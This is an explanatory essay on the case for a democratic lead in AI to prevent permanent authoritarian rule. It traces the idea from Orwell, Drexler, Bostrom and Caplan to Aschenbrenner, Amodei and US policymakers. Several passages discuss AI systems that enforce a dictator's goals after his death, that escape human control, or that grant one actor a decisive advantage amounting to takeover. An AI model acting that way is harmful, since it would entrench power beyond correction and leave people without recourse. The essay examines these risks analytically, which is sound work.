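# Authoritarian Lock-in and the Case for a Democratic Lead in AI

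## What does the argument say, and what background does it need?

Supporters of a democratic lead in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a dictatorship with very advanced AI could make its rule permanent at home and might come to dominate other countries, so democracies must build such systems first and stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the American company OpenAI, gave an influential version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has since made the case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the same reasoning to American policy, especially the sale of advanced chips to China.

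The argument is that dictators have always depended on police to make arrests, soldiers to fire on crowds and clerks to read the mail. These people can refuse, desert or turn on the ruler, and many will only go so far in cruelty. AI that could watch a population, judge who was disloyal and use force would replace them. That would remove one of the main reasons regimes fall, and a regime with such AI might never fall. If its AI were also much better than anyone else's, it might overpower other states or dictate terms to them, and then no outside power could remove it either. Several countries are trying to build this technology, and one of the strongest contenders is a one-party state. The conclusion is that democracies should build it first, stay ahead, and use their lead to keep that kind of rule from spreading.

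### The terms

An *autocracy* is a government that its citizens cannot remove by free elections. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites figures from the research institute V-Dem showing that about half of the world's countries are autocracies. Many autocrats want political obedience but leave most of private life alone, whereas a *totalitarian* regime tries to control all of public and private life. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in only four years of rule. Amodei uses the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters because a permanent autocracy of the milder sort would be very different from a permanent Khmer Rouge.

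*Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. No dictatorship has achieved it. Nazi rule lasted twelve years. The Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when 80,000 Hours reviewed the record in 2024, but war, internal resistance or a botched succession had ended most other dictatorships within a few decades. *Stable totalitarianism* is a totalitarian regime that is no longer vulnerable to these usual causes of collapse and could last indefinitely. Succession looks like the hardest of them to avoid because every dictator dies, but 80,000 Hours describes a way around it. A dictator could give an AI control of the army and the surveillance system, with orders to pursue the same goals after his death, and engineers could keep those goals from drifting by using the error-correcting methods that keep digital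 files intact.

Amodei uses *powerful AI* to mean a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government that owned such a system could, for example, direct a hundred thousand expert hackers to attack a rival's power grid overnight. Aschenbrenner usually uses a stronger term, *superintelligence*, for AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human one, inventing weapons day and night.

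Both men expect the later stages to come quickly because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, stronger AI systems. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was already producing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on its own successors, and he thought one generation might build the next by itself within a year or two. With most technologies, followers copy the leader and catch up, but a leader whose AI does its research may pull further ahead. Amodei fears that an authoritarian country will reach recursive self-improvement first.

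A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others, including nuclear states. Aschenbrenner illustrates it with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner supposes that superintelligence could produce a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of twenty or thirty years in weapons. Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. To overpower a country that has them, the leader would also have to find its submarines, stop its missiles or disable its launch systems. Aschenbrenner thinks this is likely with superintelligence,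 while Amodei says only that nobody can be confident it won't happen.

In this debate, a *lead* is a span of time. If the best Chinese model performs about as well as the best American model did eight months earlier, China is eight months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office, estimated this gap in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 (CAISI, 2026). It gave each model a capability score and each question a difficulty score, assuming that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two, and then compared the release dates of models with similar capability. DeepSeek V4 scored roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The estimate depends partly on the choice of tests, since on the tests that DeepSeek itself had chosen to report, the same model matched American systems that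 were only about two months old.

A one-month lead also does not always mean the same gap in capability. Aschenbrenner thinks that once AI does the research, a few months could separate systems at roughly human level from systems far beyond it. He also thinks a lead gives developers time to make their systems safe, so they can stop for six months to do this if they are two years ahead, but not if they are two months ahead. On LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that anyone who wants to slow down for safety needs to know how large the gap would be after American companies slowed, rather than how large it is now. That depends on how Chinese laboratories make progress. Those that mainly copy American models would tend to stall when those models stalled, while those with their own chips and ideas would keep advancing.

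### Why China, and who else is involved

Nearly every version of the argument names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), mostly because its proponents rule out other autocracies. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. North Korea is more repressive but has no significant AI industry. Some less democratic states host large datacentres, but seizing them would let those states run advanced models, not develop better ones. Amodei says China is the country that most combines AI ability, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He and Anthropic both say they have no quarrel with the Chinese people, and Amodei adds that they are the ones most likely to suffer from the party's use of AI for repression.

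The premise that China is close has grown stronger since the argument first appeared. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of second-tier American labs, and based his warning on what China might do once its leaders took AI seriously. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one ranking of coding ability, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline went too far, because UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test from the same month, placed the model well below the newest frontier systems at hacking tasks, which are more relevant to the argument than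 coding.

Four groups of actors recur in the argument. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete at the frontier of AI. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of capable Chinese developers, from specialists such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to large technology groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The US government uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. According to NIST, CAISI's parent body, President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to test Chinese models. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and its AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI in the economy and government.

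It is doubtful that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal in AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, but also divergent national strategies. Gul says American companies are pursuing general, human-like intelligence while China cares more about practical uses. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good. Proponents also tend to treat Chinese companies and the CCP as a single actor, which Anthropic justifies by saying that the companies are under the party's jurisdiction and control. That is a reason to think the party could commandeer a company's AI, but it does not establish that the party is now directing a drive for superintelligence.

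### Three outcomes

Discussions of AI and tyranny often run together three outcomes that need different evidence.

The least demanding form of lock-in is permanent repression inside one country. The regime needs AI good enough to replace its enforcers and outmatch its own citizens, but its strength relative to foreign powers matters little. The technical bar may also be lower than "powerful AI" or "superintelligence" suggests, because reading everyone's messages requires tireless competence more than exceptional intelligence. Amodei thinks this could be the default outcome within China. 80,000 Hours considers entrenchment inside one great power perhaps the most likely way for totalitarian rule to shape the distant future. Other countries could remain free, and their armies, trade and ideas would continue to put pressure on the regime.

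Another possibility is a world split among repressive blocs, in which several powers have strong AI, none can overpower the others, and each holds down its own population. Amodei compares this to George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three superstates fight without end and no one inside them is free. The comparison illustrates that a balance of power protects governments from one another but does nothing for the people they rule. For the split to cover the whole world, though, today's democracies would also have to become repressive. That would take a failure at home or a conquest, since nothing in China's laboratories would directly make them repressive.

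A single global dictatorship is the worst case and has the most demanding requirements. One regime must gain a decisive advantage, choose to use it, win, and then hold the entire world against revolt, decay and the death of its leaders. It would, however, face no outside pressure, since no foreign states would remain. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, by any route, at below 1 percent over roughly the next century, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. The figure is low partly because the group gives a dictator trying to rule forever only a 5 percent chance of success even if the technology allows it. These numbers are guesses, and they concern regimes that last for centuries or millennia. A dictatorship that used AI to survive an extra forty years could ruin many millions of lives, but it would not count toward the estimate.

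Of the three, a democratic lead helps most directly against global dictatorship, since no autocracy can overpower everyone while democracies have the stronger systems. By itself it does much less against repression inside one country, because a ruler whose AI is a year or two behind America's may still be far ahead of his subjects. In Anthropic's own favourable scenario, American laboratories are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and China gets comparable systems in 2029 or 2030, so the lead only delays the danger to Chinese dissidents. To prevent the repression, democracies would have to do something with their lead, such as withholding chips for much longer or, as Amodei hopes, containing autocracies and limiting what they do with AI. Someone who favours a democratic lead out of concern for people in China therefore needs quite different things from it than someone who fears conquest.

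### What remains to settle

The strength of the argument depends on several questions that its basic statement doesn't answer. Would automated police and surveillance remove the things that have brought dictators down, or would a ruler with perfect enforcers still fall to rivals, blunders and ignorance of what his subjects think? Could a country with a lead of months, or even two years, defeat a state with nuclear weapons? How much can anyone infer about a CCP with superintelligence from what it has done with ordinary AI and ordinary power? Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions.

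Democracies that win the lead could misuse it too. A drone army that needs only a handful of operators is dangerous under any government, and Amodei lists democracies with advanced AI directly after the CCP among the actors who worry him. A reader can also share his fear of AI-enabled dictatorship but reject his remedy. He has used the name "entente" for a coalition of democracies that would win an AI lead and use it to gain military superiority. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Does hurrying to stay ahead make it more likely that someone builds an AI that nobody controls, and if so, is that a worse danger than the dictatorship the hurry was meant to prevent?

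## Where did the idea of permanent totalitarianism come from?

The fear of permanent tyranny is decades older than the proposal that democracies should prevent it by winning the AI race. It took its modern form in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). The writers who developed the idea over the next seventy years worried about anyone gaining permanent control, and several thought concentrated power was dangerous whoever held it first.

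### Orwell's regime without weak points

The three warring superstates of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, are so evenly matched that no two of them together could conquer the third. The war suits all three governments because it uses up goods that would otherwise make people richer and harder to rule, and because it keeps people from meeting foreigners and finding out whether life is better elsewhere.

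According to a forbidden book inside the novel, rulers can fall in only four ways: a foreign power conquers them, misgovernment drives the masses to revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms beneath them, or they lose the confidence and will to govern. Oceania's ruling Party is protected against each. The military stalemate rules out conquest, and the masses do not revolt because they have nothing to compare their poverty with. Police watch the middle ranks through telescreens, which are two-way televisions. The Party also trains its members to believe whatever it tells them, even when their memories contradict it. A leader's death hardly matters, since the Party's figurehead, Big Brother, may not be a real person, and a ruling group lasts as long as it can choose its successors.

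Later writers on lock-in mostly kept Orwell's method of listing the things that bring regimes down and asking whether a ruler could prevent each one. In a 1945 essay, *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell also argued that cheap, simple weapons help ordinary people resist their rulers, while expensive ones favour despots. Since few states could afford atomic bombs, he expected two or three superstates to divide the world between them. But he gave readers of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* no superstate to support. Even Oceania, which contains Britain and the Americas, is a tyranny that grew out of a revolution at home.

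### Drexler's "leading force"

Orwell's superstates never get far ahead of one another. In *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) considered what would happen if one power did. He was writing about nanotechnology, in particular "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He called whoever developed them first the "leading force", presumably an organisation controlled by a government or group of governments.

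Drexler thought the leading force would probably gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage", partly because of AI. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than human ones, they would do a million years of ordinary engineering in a single year. Aschenbrenner's calculation about leads in AI and in weapons works the same way, with a much smaller multiplier. Drexler also expected that if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt, the leading force would use its strength to stop any opponent from catching up. And he saw that states had always been restrained by needing their people as workers, and that this restraint would disappear once machines could do the work.

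Drexler advised citizens of democracies to think as if they could make policy for the leading force. He believed that cooperating democracies were ahead at the time, and he hoped they would stay ahead and use their lead to buy time. They could give the world "limited assemblers" that made only harmless products, so that other countries had less reason to develop the technology themselves, and meanwhile build "active shields", automated defences against self-copying weapons. He expected others to develop the technology eventually. Only policing on a totalitarian scale could stop them for good, and he thought that roughly as dangerous as the threat it was meant to prevent.

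This is the nearest thing to the democratic-lead argument in the early literature. Its main threat, however, was a destructive machine that copied itself, and a dictatorship was only one of the actors that might release it. He and his collaborators also did not treat a race as attractive. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the follow-up book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe resents it and the United States hurries to catch up. The three blocs, all democratic, each begin military research, some of it secret, and strategists who game out the consequences "come away shaken".

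### Bostrom's single decision-maker

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put permanent tyranny in the same category as human extinction. He defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, a repressive world government that lasted forever would count even if it killed nobody, while a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not count, because humanity could recover from it.

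Bostrom described two versions of permanent totalitarianism. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, halts technological progress, and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. In the other, the rulers have advanced technology but allow only a small part of the good it could do. He thought a small group might bring this about if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals, because the future would then reflect the peculiar values of its owners or designers. This scenario does not depend on whether the group lives in an autocracy or a democracy.

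Some of his policy advice could encourage supporters of a democratic lead. He argued that a powerful nation or coalition might have to use force against a country that kept developing dangerous nanotechnology and refused regulation. He also thought that technologies which help attackers and defenders equally were worth having when "responsible" countries developed them, since they would increase those countries' superiority over potential enemies. But he considered force a last resort, to be used only after persuasion and pressure had failed. For the long run, he recommended gradually replacing national security through unilateral strength with an international system that could prevent arms races.

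The paper's appendix introduced the term *singleton*, still used in the debate, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) specified that this agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One route was a breakthrough in AI that let the leader keep everyone else from catching up. With good enough surveillance and security technology, the result might be "perpetually stable".

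A singleton could do some good. It could avoid arms races, for instance, because it would have no rivals. But Bostrom worried that everything would depend on one authority. When one country among many adopts a ruinous system, others overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign technology comes in, and reformers can look to happier neighbours as a model. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. He added that one nation could do harm by creating a singleton by force while others still had significant power, though trying to prevent one could also do harm.

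A coalition of democracies that gained a decisive advantage and used it to prevent every other country from catching up would itself be creating a singleton, which is awkward for the case for a democratic lead. A democratic singleton might be much better than one created by a dictatorship, but it would carry the same risk of leaving nobody outside to correct its mistakes.

### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

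Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković then asked the economist Bryan Caplan to write about totalitarianism for a book on global catastrophes. Caplan noted on the blog Econlib (2005) that most of the other contributors were natural scientists working on subjects like asteroids and nuclear war. His chapter is the most detailed of the early treatments, and its argument is based on history.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, began with the fact that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians but did not last very long. There may be little to fear if something inherent in totalitarianism ended them, but if they ended by luck, a future tyrant could learn from their mistakes. He admitted that the evidence is thin because there are so few cases, with the fall of the whole Soviet bloc counting as roughly one.

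Caplan attributes the end of totalitarianism in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China largely to luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened only under their successors. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers, and demoralised party members by admitting that Stalin had been a tyrant. His colleagues later removed him and suppressed discussion of the past. By 1985, however, reliable veterans of the Stalin years were old and few, and the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms ran out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in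 1976, in effect privatised farming, and moved towards a market economy. Caplan describes the resulting system as authoritarian but no longer totalitarian.

Caplan rejects the usual explanation that communism changed because it did not work. He argues that communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks the Soviet Politburo, the party's top committee, could have saved the system by considering only hard-liners for leader, and that Mao could have had Deng killed. This may have been harder than he suggests, because sceptics learn to look like hard-liners in a country where expressing doubt is dangerous. Caplan himself concedes that perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's change of course.

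Caplan argues that the successors lost faith because they could see other countries. People in the free world were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were especially likely to travel and find this out. A regime could protect its future leaders from doubt by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian states depend on ideas from abroad, so an isolated one would stagnate and eventually become weak enough for its neighbours to overwhelm.

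That dilemma would disappear if no free countries were left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate in safety, and its officials would have no evidence that a better life was possible. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, like Orwell's, would be nearly as stable, because each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. Milder autocracies face a much weaker form of the dilemma. Many give their citizens reasonable prosperity, so they can allow foreign contact without demoralising them much. Caplan thought this helped explain why ordinary authoritarian rule has been so durable. It also suggests that free neighbours might do less to change today's China than they did to change the Soviet Union.

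### Technology, world government and Caplan's odds

Caplan looked for technologies that could solve the problem of succession. He thought better surveillance would make dissidents easier to catch but would probably not make a regime last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin already had enough surveillance to keep its people in fear, which it did by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics who might rise to the top of the party.

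He therefore worried about technologies that could find or prevent them. Brain scans might reveal what officials really believed. Drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. Because political attitudes are partly inherited, a regime might exclude people from the party based on their genes, or even breed loyal citizens. It could also avoid succession by keeping the same leader alive. Caplan thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been able to keep them in peak condition.

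AI does not appear on this list, but it could do several of the same jobs. A system that read every official's messages might detect hidden doubt, and one that carried out a dead ruler's orders would do roughly what Caplan expected life extension to do. His history is harder to reconcile with the claim that police and soldiers are the weak point of a dictatorship. In his account of the Soviet and Chinese cases, the enforcers did their work and the change came from the top. If he is right, using AI to replace police and soldiers would do less to preserve a dictatorship than using it to replace the ruler's successors.

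Caplan then asked himself how likely it was that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He said 5 percent, while admitting that guesswork went into the figure. He also gave the odds under various conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
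| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's estimate changes by a factor of about three depending on who controls the technology, and by a factor of 250 depending on whether the world unifies politically. His figures also imply, though he did not say so, that he thought a single world state at most 20 percent likely, since he put the risk at 25 percent under such a state and 5 percent overall. Spread evenly over ten centuries, his 5 percent is about half a percent per century, which is compatible with the estimate of below 1 percent in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile that cites his chapter.

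Caplan concluded that world government was the political development most worth avoiding. He thought it was more likely to grow out of voluntary unions like the European Union, or agencies set up to deal with global problems such as climate change, than out of conquest. It would begin democratically but might later decay, with no free countries left to act as a safety valve. He was especially afraid that people would use exaggerated predictions of doom to justify it. On Econlib (2008), he repeated that people who look to world government for protection from global catastrophes might be preparing the way for a greater one.

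Bostrom objected that a nation that made a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might subjugate the rest of the world without any democratic process. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible for the first mover to keep its monopoly long enough to do this. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models supports Caplan so far. But he assumes that a lead of a few months is too short to matter, which Aschenbrenner and others who believe in recursive self-improvement deny.

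### Dafoe, Ord and MacAskill

AI became central to the subject in 2018. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He wrote that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to leaders. Autonomous weapons, for example, would let a dictator repress people without his officers' consent. Aschenbrenner and Amodei later emphasised this mechanism, but Dafoe warned that it would make *democracies* vulnerable to a slide into totalitarianism or to capture from within.

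Another of his four risks was that countries racing to build advanced AI would neglect safety and produce systems that did not share human values. He wrote that it was imperative to look for ways to avoid such a race or end one already under way, and he compared possible solutions, from informal norms to an international body with a monopoly on the technology. He also asked whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and suggested that, if so, the leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. He left two related questions for researchers: whether one side could form a winning coalition, and how to keep any powerful global institution from becoming totalitarian. His acknowledgements thank Dario Amodei, among others, so Amodei, who later championed the argument, was in touch with this circle six years before he proposed the entente.

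In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord divided permanent dystopias into three kinds. In an *enforced* dystopia, a small group imposes a terrible world on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an *undesired* one, competition or population pressure produces a world that hardly anybody wants, and people cannot coordinate to prevent it. In a *desired* one, people want their world because they share a mistaken belief, such as a religion or ideology that blinds them to a great injustice. A democratic lead in AI is meant to prevent the enforced kind. It has no obvious effect on the desired kind, which a free people could choose for themselves, and an uncontrolled race could itself lead to the undesired kind. Ord recommended that humanity first reduce the risks of permanent disaster, then reflect for a long time before making any irreversible choice.

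William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, extended the idea of lock-in from regimes to values in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His main historical case was ancient China, where Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence for several centuries. The Qin dynasty, which unified the country in 221 BC, adopted Legalism and tried to suppress rival schools, but it fell after about fifteen years. The Han dynasty eventually promoted Confucianism, which remained the official doctrine for most of the next two thousand years. The case shows that a victory at the right moment can last a very long time. The Qin's failure also shows that force alone may not be enough.

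MacAskill also thought the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Most societies had accepted slavery for millennia, and the campaign that changed their minds succeeded for partly accidental reasons. This bears on who should win, because a government of the early 1700s that was able to lock in its values could have made slavery permanent, and many of the people responsible would have thought themselves decent. Our own values probably also contain errors that we cannot see. MacAskill therefore favoured a world with diverse societies, free debate and room to change course. He accepted that this might require locking in some rules, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in. In the same year Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the technical case that AI could preserve a regime's goals, and in 2025 MacAskill returned to how early events could shape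 the long-run future.

### From avoiding lock-in to winning first

None of the writers from Bostrom to MacAskill concluded that one group of countries should hurry to build advanced AI before another. Drexler had come closest, but he was writing about nanotechnology. Aschenbrenner made the case for building AI first prominent in June 2024, with the CCP as the rival, and Amodei followed in October with his proposal for an entente of democracies.

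The newer argument depends on superintelligence being only a few years away and giving its first owner a decisive advantage. If both conditions hold, there won't be time for the long period of reflection Ord wanted or for the institutions Dafoe hoped for, which might take decades to build. The practical choice is then who gets the advantage, and a coalition of democracies looks much better than the CCP. Someone who rejects either condition has less reason to give up the older advice to keep power divided and avoid irreversible steps.

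Caplan's chapter can support either side, depending on what the democracies do with their lead. If they use it to stay secure while other countries remain independent, they preserve the free neighbours whose example, in his view, did so much to undo Soviet totalitarianism. If they use it to subdue every rival, they create a single world government, which he gave a 25 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. A democratic start would not have reassured him, because he expected any world government to begin that way.

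## Who makes the case for a democratic lead, and how do they put it?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also made the newer argument in July 2024, after Aschenbrenner's essays and before Amodei's. The three men feared somewhat different things and had different plans for the lead. Over the next two years, American politicians adopted a simpler version of the argument, while Amodei and Anthropic developed it in more detail.

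### Aschenbrenner: win, then offer a deal

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that dictators with superintelligence could "lock in their power" by removing nearly every danger they have faced in the past. They would have automated police and surveillance, lie detectors that almost never erred, and robot soldiers that obeyed only them, so coups and popular uprisings would no longer threaten them.

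Aschenbrenner does not know the CCP's intentions, and he accepts that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. He still argues that the United States must win as a precaution, because the party's record is bad, similar dictators have behaved badly, and nobody could undo a mistake. But officials in Beijing don't know what an American government with superintelligence would do either. If he is right that whoever leads in AI could disarm every rival, they also have good reason to hurry.

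He thought China had a clear route to catching up. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, an earlier American AI chip, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could easily steal whatever else it needed, including their methods or a finished model. Most urgently, he wanted the laboratories to lock down their secrets within 12 to 24 months. He also wanted the largest datacentres built in the United States, and AI companies to work with the military and intelligence agencies.

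Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty on superintelligence as fanciful. He argued that nuclear arms control was stable in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating, whereas a state that secretly broke a superintelligence treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months. He preferred to wait until the United States was clearly going to win and then offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He took the idea from nuclear policy, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not building bombs.

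The promise not to interfere would protect democracies from attack but leave the CCP in charge of its own people, so the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner describes could still arise inside China, with American consent.

### Altman: a choice between two kinds of AI

Altman argued in the *Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power", with no third option (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He warned that if such governments took the lead, they could make companies in America and elsewhere hand over their users' data and could build a new generation of cyberweapons.

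He asked for a coalition led by the United States. He wanted governments and industry to improve security so that the coalition kept its lead, build many more datacentres and power plants, and write clear rules on AI exports and foreign investment. He also wanted them to create international bodies to set norms for AI, perhaps modelled on ICANN, the organisation that manages internet addresses. In an interview published the same day, Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that politicians were not taking the matter seriously enough.

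Altman makes weaker claims than Aschenbrenner. He says that authoritarian governments would use AI to stay in power, but his argument does not depend on a decisive advantage or on robots replacing police, and most of his proposals concern whose technology the world uses and who writes the rules for it.

### Amodei's entente

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases and making poor countries rich. He is much less hopeful about politics. He thinks AI will favour health by its nature, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy in the same way. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance are especially useful to autocrats. He notes that earlier optimists were wrong to expect trade to liberalise China and democracy to triumph for good after the Cold War. He concludes that people who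 want AI to favour democracy will have to fight for that outcome.

Amodei called his proposal the *entente*, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Even a temporary lead might be enough for the coalition to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits, which he called the carrot, to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the competition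 and taking the same bargain. The result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei hoped that the lead would also change autocracies from within. He suggested that democracies could use their better AI to answer propaganda and to offer people in closed countries information and AI services that their governments could not block. He cited Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on a population. Amodei thought that an AI more skilled at this than Popović, available to everyone, could help dissidents everywhere.

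The two halves of this plan work against each other. An autocrat might give up a military contest in exchange for medicine and growth, but he has much less reason to do so if the other side also means to give his subjects a tool for overthrowing him. Amodei accepts that the plan would be very hard to carry out and would need extraordinarily wise decisions about balancing threats and rewards. Tegmark says that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

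### The argument in Washington

American politicians mostly kept the part of the argument about competition between free and authoritarian countries and dropped much of the rest. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to Ahram Online's *JD Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit*. He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Vance used the rivalry as a reason to worry less about safety, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly because it gives developers time for safety.

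Republicans and Democrats both use the argument. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the question was whether "freedom or digital tyranny" would shape the future. He wanted airtight export controls and a law requiring advanced chips to report their location, so that the government could detect smuggling. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said China was making an all-out push for human-level AI, which would inevitably try to surveil and suppress Americans. But he also showed a clip from *The Matrix*, in which machines have escaped human control, and said nobody should release an American or a Chinese system until they knew it was safe.

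The witnesses also disagreed about how much to fear the technology itself. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence research centre, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that America could lose by letting its fears slow it down, or by continuing to let China take its ideas. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said the country was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, in which he thought humanity was racing against time. He wanted America to win the competition with China, but also to hold narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

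By 2026 this language was common. MeriTalk reported that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, had told a hearing that American leadership "benefits the free world" while China would spread "authoritarian values". Senator Jim Banks called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one, according to his office (2026). Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) described talk of an arms race as routine, and Republican congressman Blake Moore worried that the words were already losing their impact.

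### Amodei's five defences

In January 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to write about dangers. He feared that autocrats who no longer needed human enforcers would use AI for weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He also feared that a country with powerful AI could dominate countries without it, and he compared such a contest to a war between humans and mice. He thought the two together could produce a global totalitarian dictatorship.

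He proposed five defences, and thought the most important might be to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and datacentres to the CCP. China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and he expected powerful AI to arrive within those years. He rejected the claim that America wins by spreading its technology, which he compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also wanted democracies to have AI for their own defence, which is why Anthropic supplies it to American and allied military and intelligence agencies. He said democracies should use it to protect countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan, and to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

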